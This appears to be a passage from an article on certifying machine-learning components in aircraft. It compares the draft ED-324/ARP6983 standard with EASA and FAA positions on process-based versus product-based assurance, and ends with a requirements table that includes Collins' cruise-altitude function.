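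Even one function can need a great deal of data. Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix said that developers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system for detecting traffic. That is over ten times the 1,600 encounters in the pairwise plan for the traffic camera, but about a sixth of the 102,400 in the full plan. Damush wants regulators to accept more evidence from simulation. Simulation would help to cover the remaining combinations, but developers would have to show that the simulated images are realistic.

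Durand would also like to update trained models periodically without repeating the full certification. None of the current proposals offers a simple way to do this. The applicant would have to agree in advance which tests are enough to show that the new model is no worse than the old one, including in rare conditions.

### Assuring the process or the product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects to the draft standard mainly because it concentrates on how developers make a model and not on evaluating the model they install. The agency would prefer requirements on its six characteristics of a trained model.

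DO-178C also relies heavily on process, and the FAA accepts it. But programmers who follow DO-178C leave records that a reviewer can use to trace each requirement to the code. Two teams that follow the same process for machine learning can produce networks that give different answers to a new image. The records may be equally good for both networks, so somebody has to examine the networks themselves to find out which is safer.

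Kim Wasson of Joby drew the same distinction at an RTCA workshop in November 2023. According to RTCA's (2023) summary of the talk, process assurance concerns quality and control during development. For performance assurance, Wasson asked for more precise requirements on the learned function, thorough validation, openly stated reasons and a body of knowledge that has been checked. Wasson also wanted the industry to agree on a minimal interface for ML items. These demands arise because performance assurance relies on the finished product, and an evaluator can test only what the requirements specify.

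The committee defended its draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE called the approach performance-based, arguing that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They said system-level requirements would guide the model's performance as well as the data and the process. They also cited the draft's hazard assessment, its limit at level C and its ban on learning in service. These safeguards limit the harm a bad model could do, but they are not evidence that a model is good. The committee's stronger point is that the process requires the developer to set and meet performance thresholds.

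Evaluating only the product has two weaknesses. Tests become impractical as the potential failures become more severe. The strength of the test results as evidence also depends on facts about development that are not visible in the finished model. For example, an evaluator cannot tell from the weights whether the developers trained the network on the test images. In the runway-sign study by Dmitriev and colleagues, only the record of repeated retraining showed that the high test score was weak evidence.

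An authority could avoid the second weakness by keeping its own secret test data. But it would need new recordings for each camera and ODD, and applicants would learn something about the data each time they failed and tried again.

The choice matters most when a company buys a model without its training records. Under the draft standard, the company could not show that it had managed the data properly, however well the model performed. Under a purely product-based approach, the model could be acceptable if it passed enough tests. It probably would not be acceptable under the FAA's approach, because one of that approach's six characteristics is the completeness of the data used to build the model. This makes the FAA's approach closer to the draft standard than the terms "process" and "performance" suggest.

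The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, so not all pilots would agree with Ford that the implementation does not matter to them. Applied strictly, the association's criterion would rule out most vision networks, however well they performed in tests. EASA's position is more moderate because it allows other safety measures to compensate for the parts of a system that nobody can explain.

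### What each proposal would require

Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to prepare for whichever authority's demands are stricter until the two authorities agree on a common process. An applicant can do this with one set of requirements. The Collins column lists what Collins is known to have submitted.

| Kind of requirement | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | EASA | FAA | Collins cruise-level function |
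|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Functional requirements for the ML constituent, validated as correct and complete | Intended task, the decisions it may influence, and explanations for users | Intended function, with crew and system duties stated separately | Recommend cruise altitudes to the pilot |
| ODD | Conditions for the constituent, used to plan its data | A defined domain, with evidence that data and tests cover all of it | Behaviour both inside and outside the ODD | Conditions in which the network is expected to operate |
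| Data | Criteria for quality, collection, preparation and division | Complete, representative, accurate and traceable data, with independent test data | Modelling data that covers all valid inputs | Description of the datasets and how Collins collected and selected them |
| Performance | Thresholds and accepted errors, preserved in the onboard version | Measures, limits on the generalisation gap, and monitoring in service | Precision, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity | Test results for accuracy and reliability |
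| Containment of errors | Hazard assessment and conventional system safety process; nothing above level C | Extra safety measures for what nobody can explain; initially nothing at level A or B | Failures reduced to an acceptable level under existing rules; monitors still a research topic | The pilot decides; level D |
| Security | Outside the first issue | Identify attacks, reduce the risks and show that the measures work | Case-by-case conditions that are not specific to machine learning | None described |
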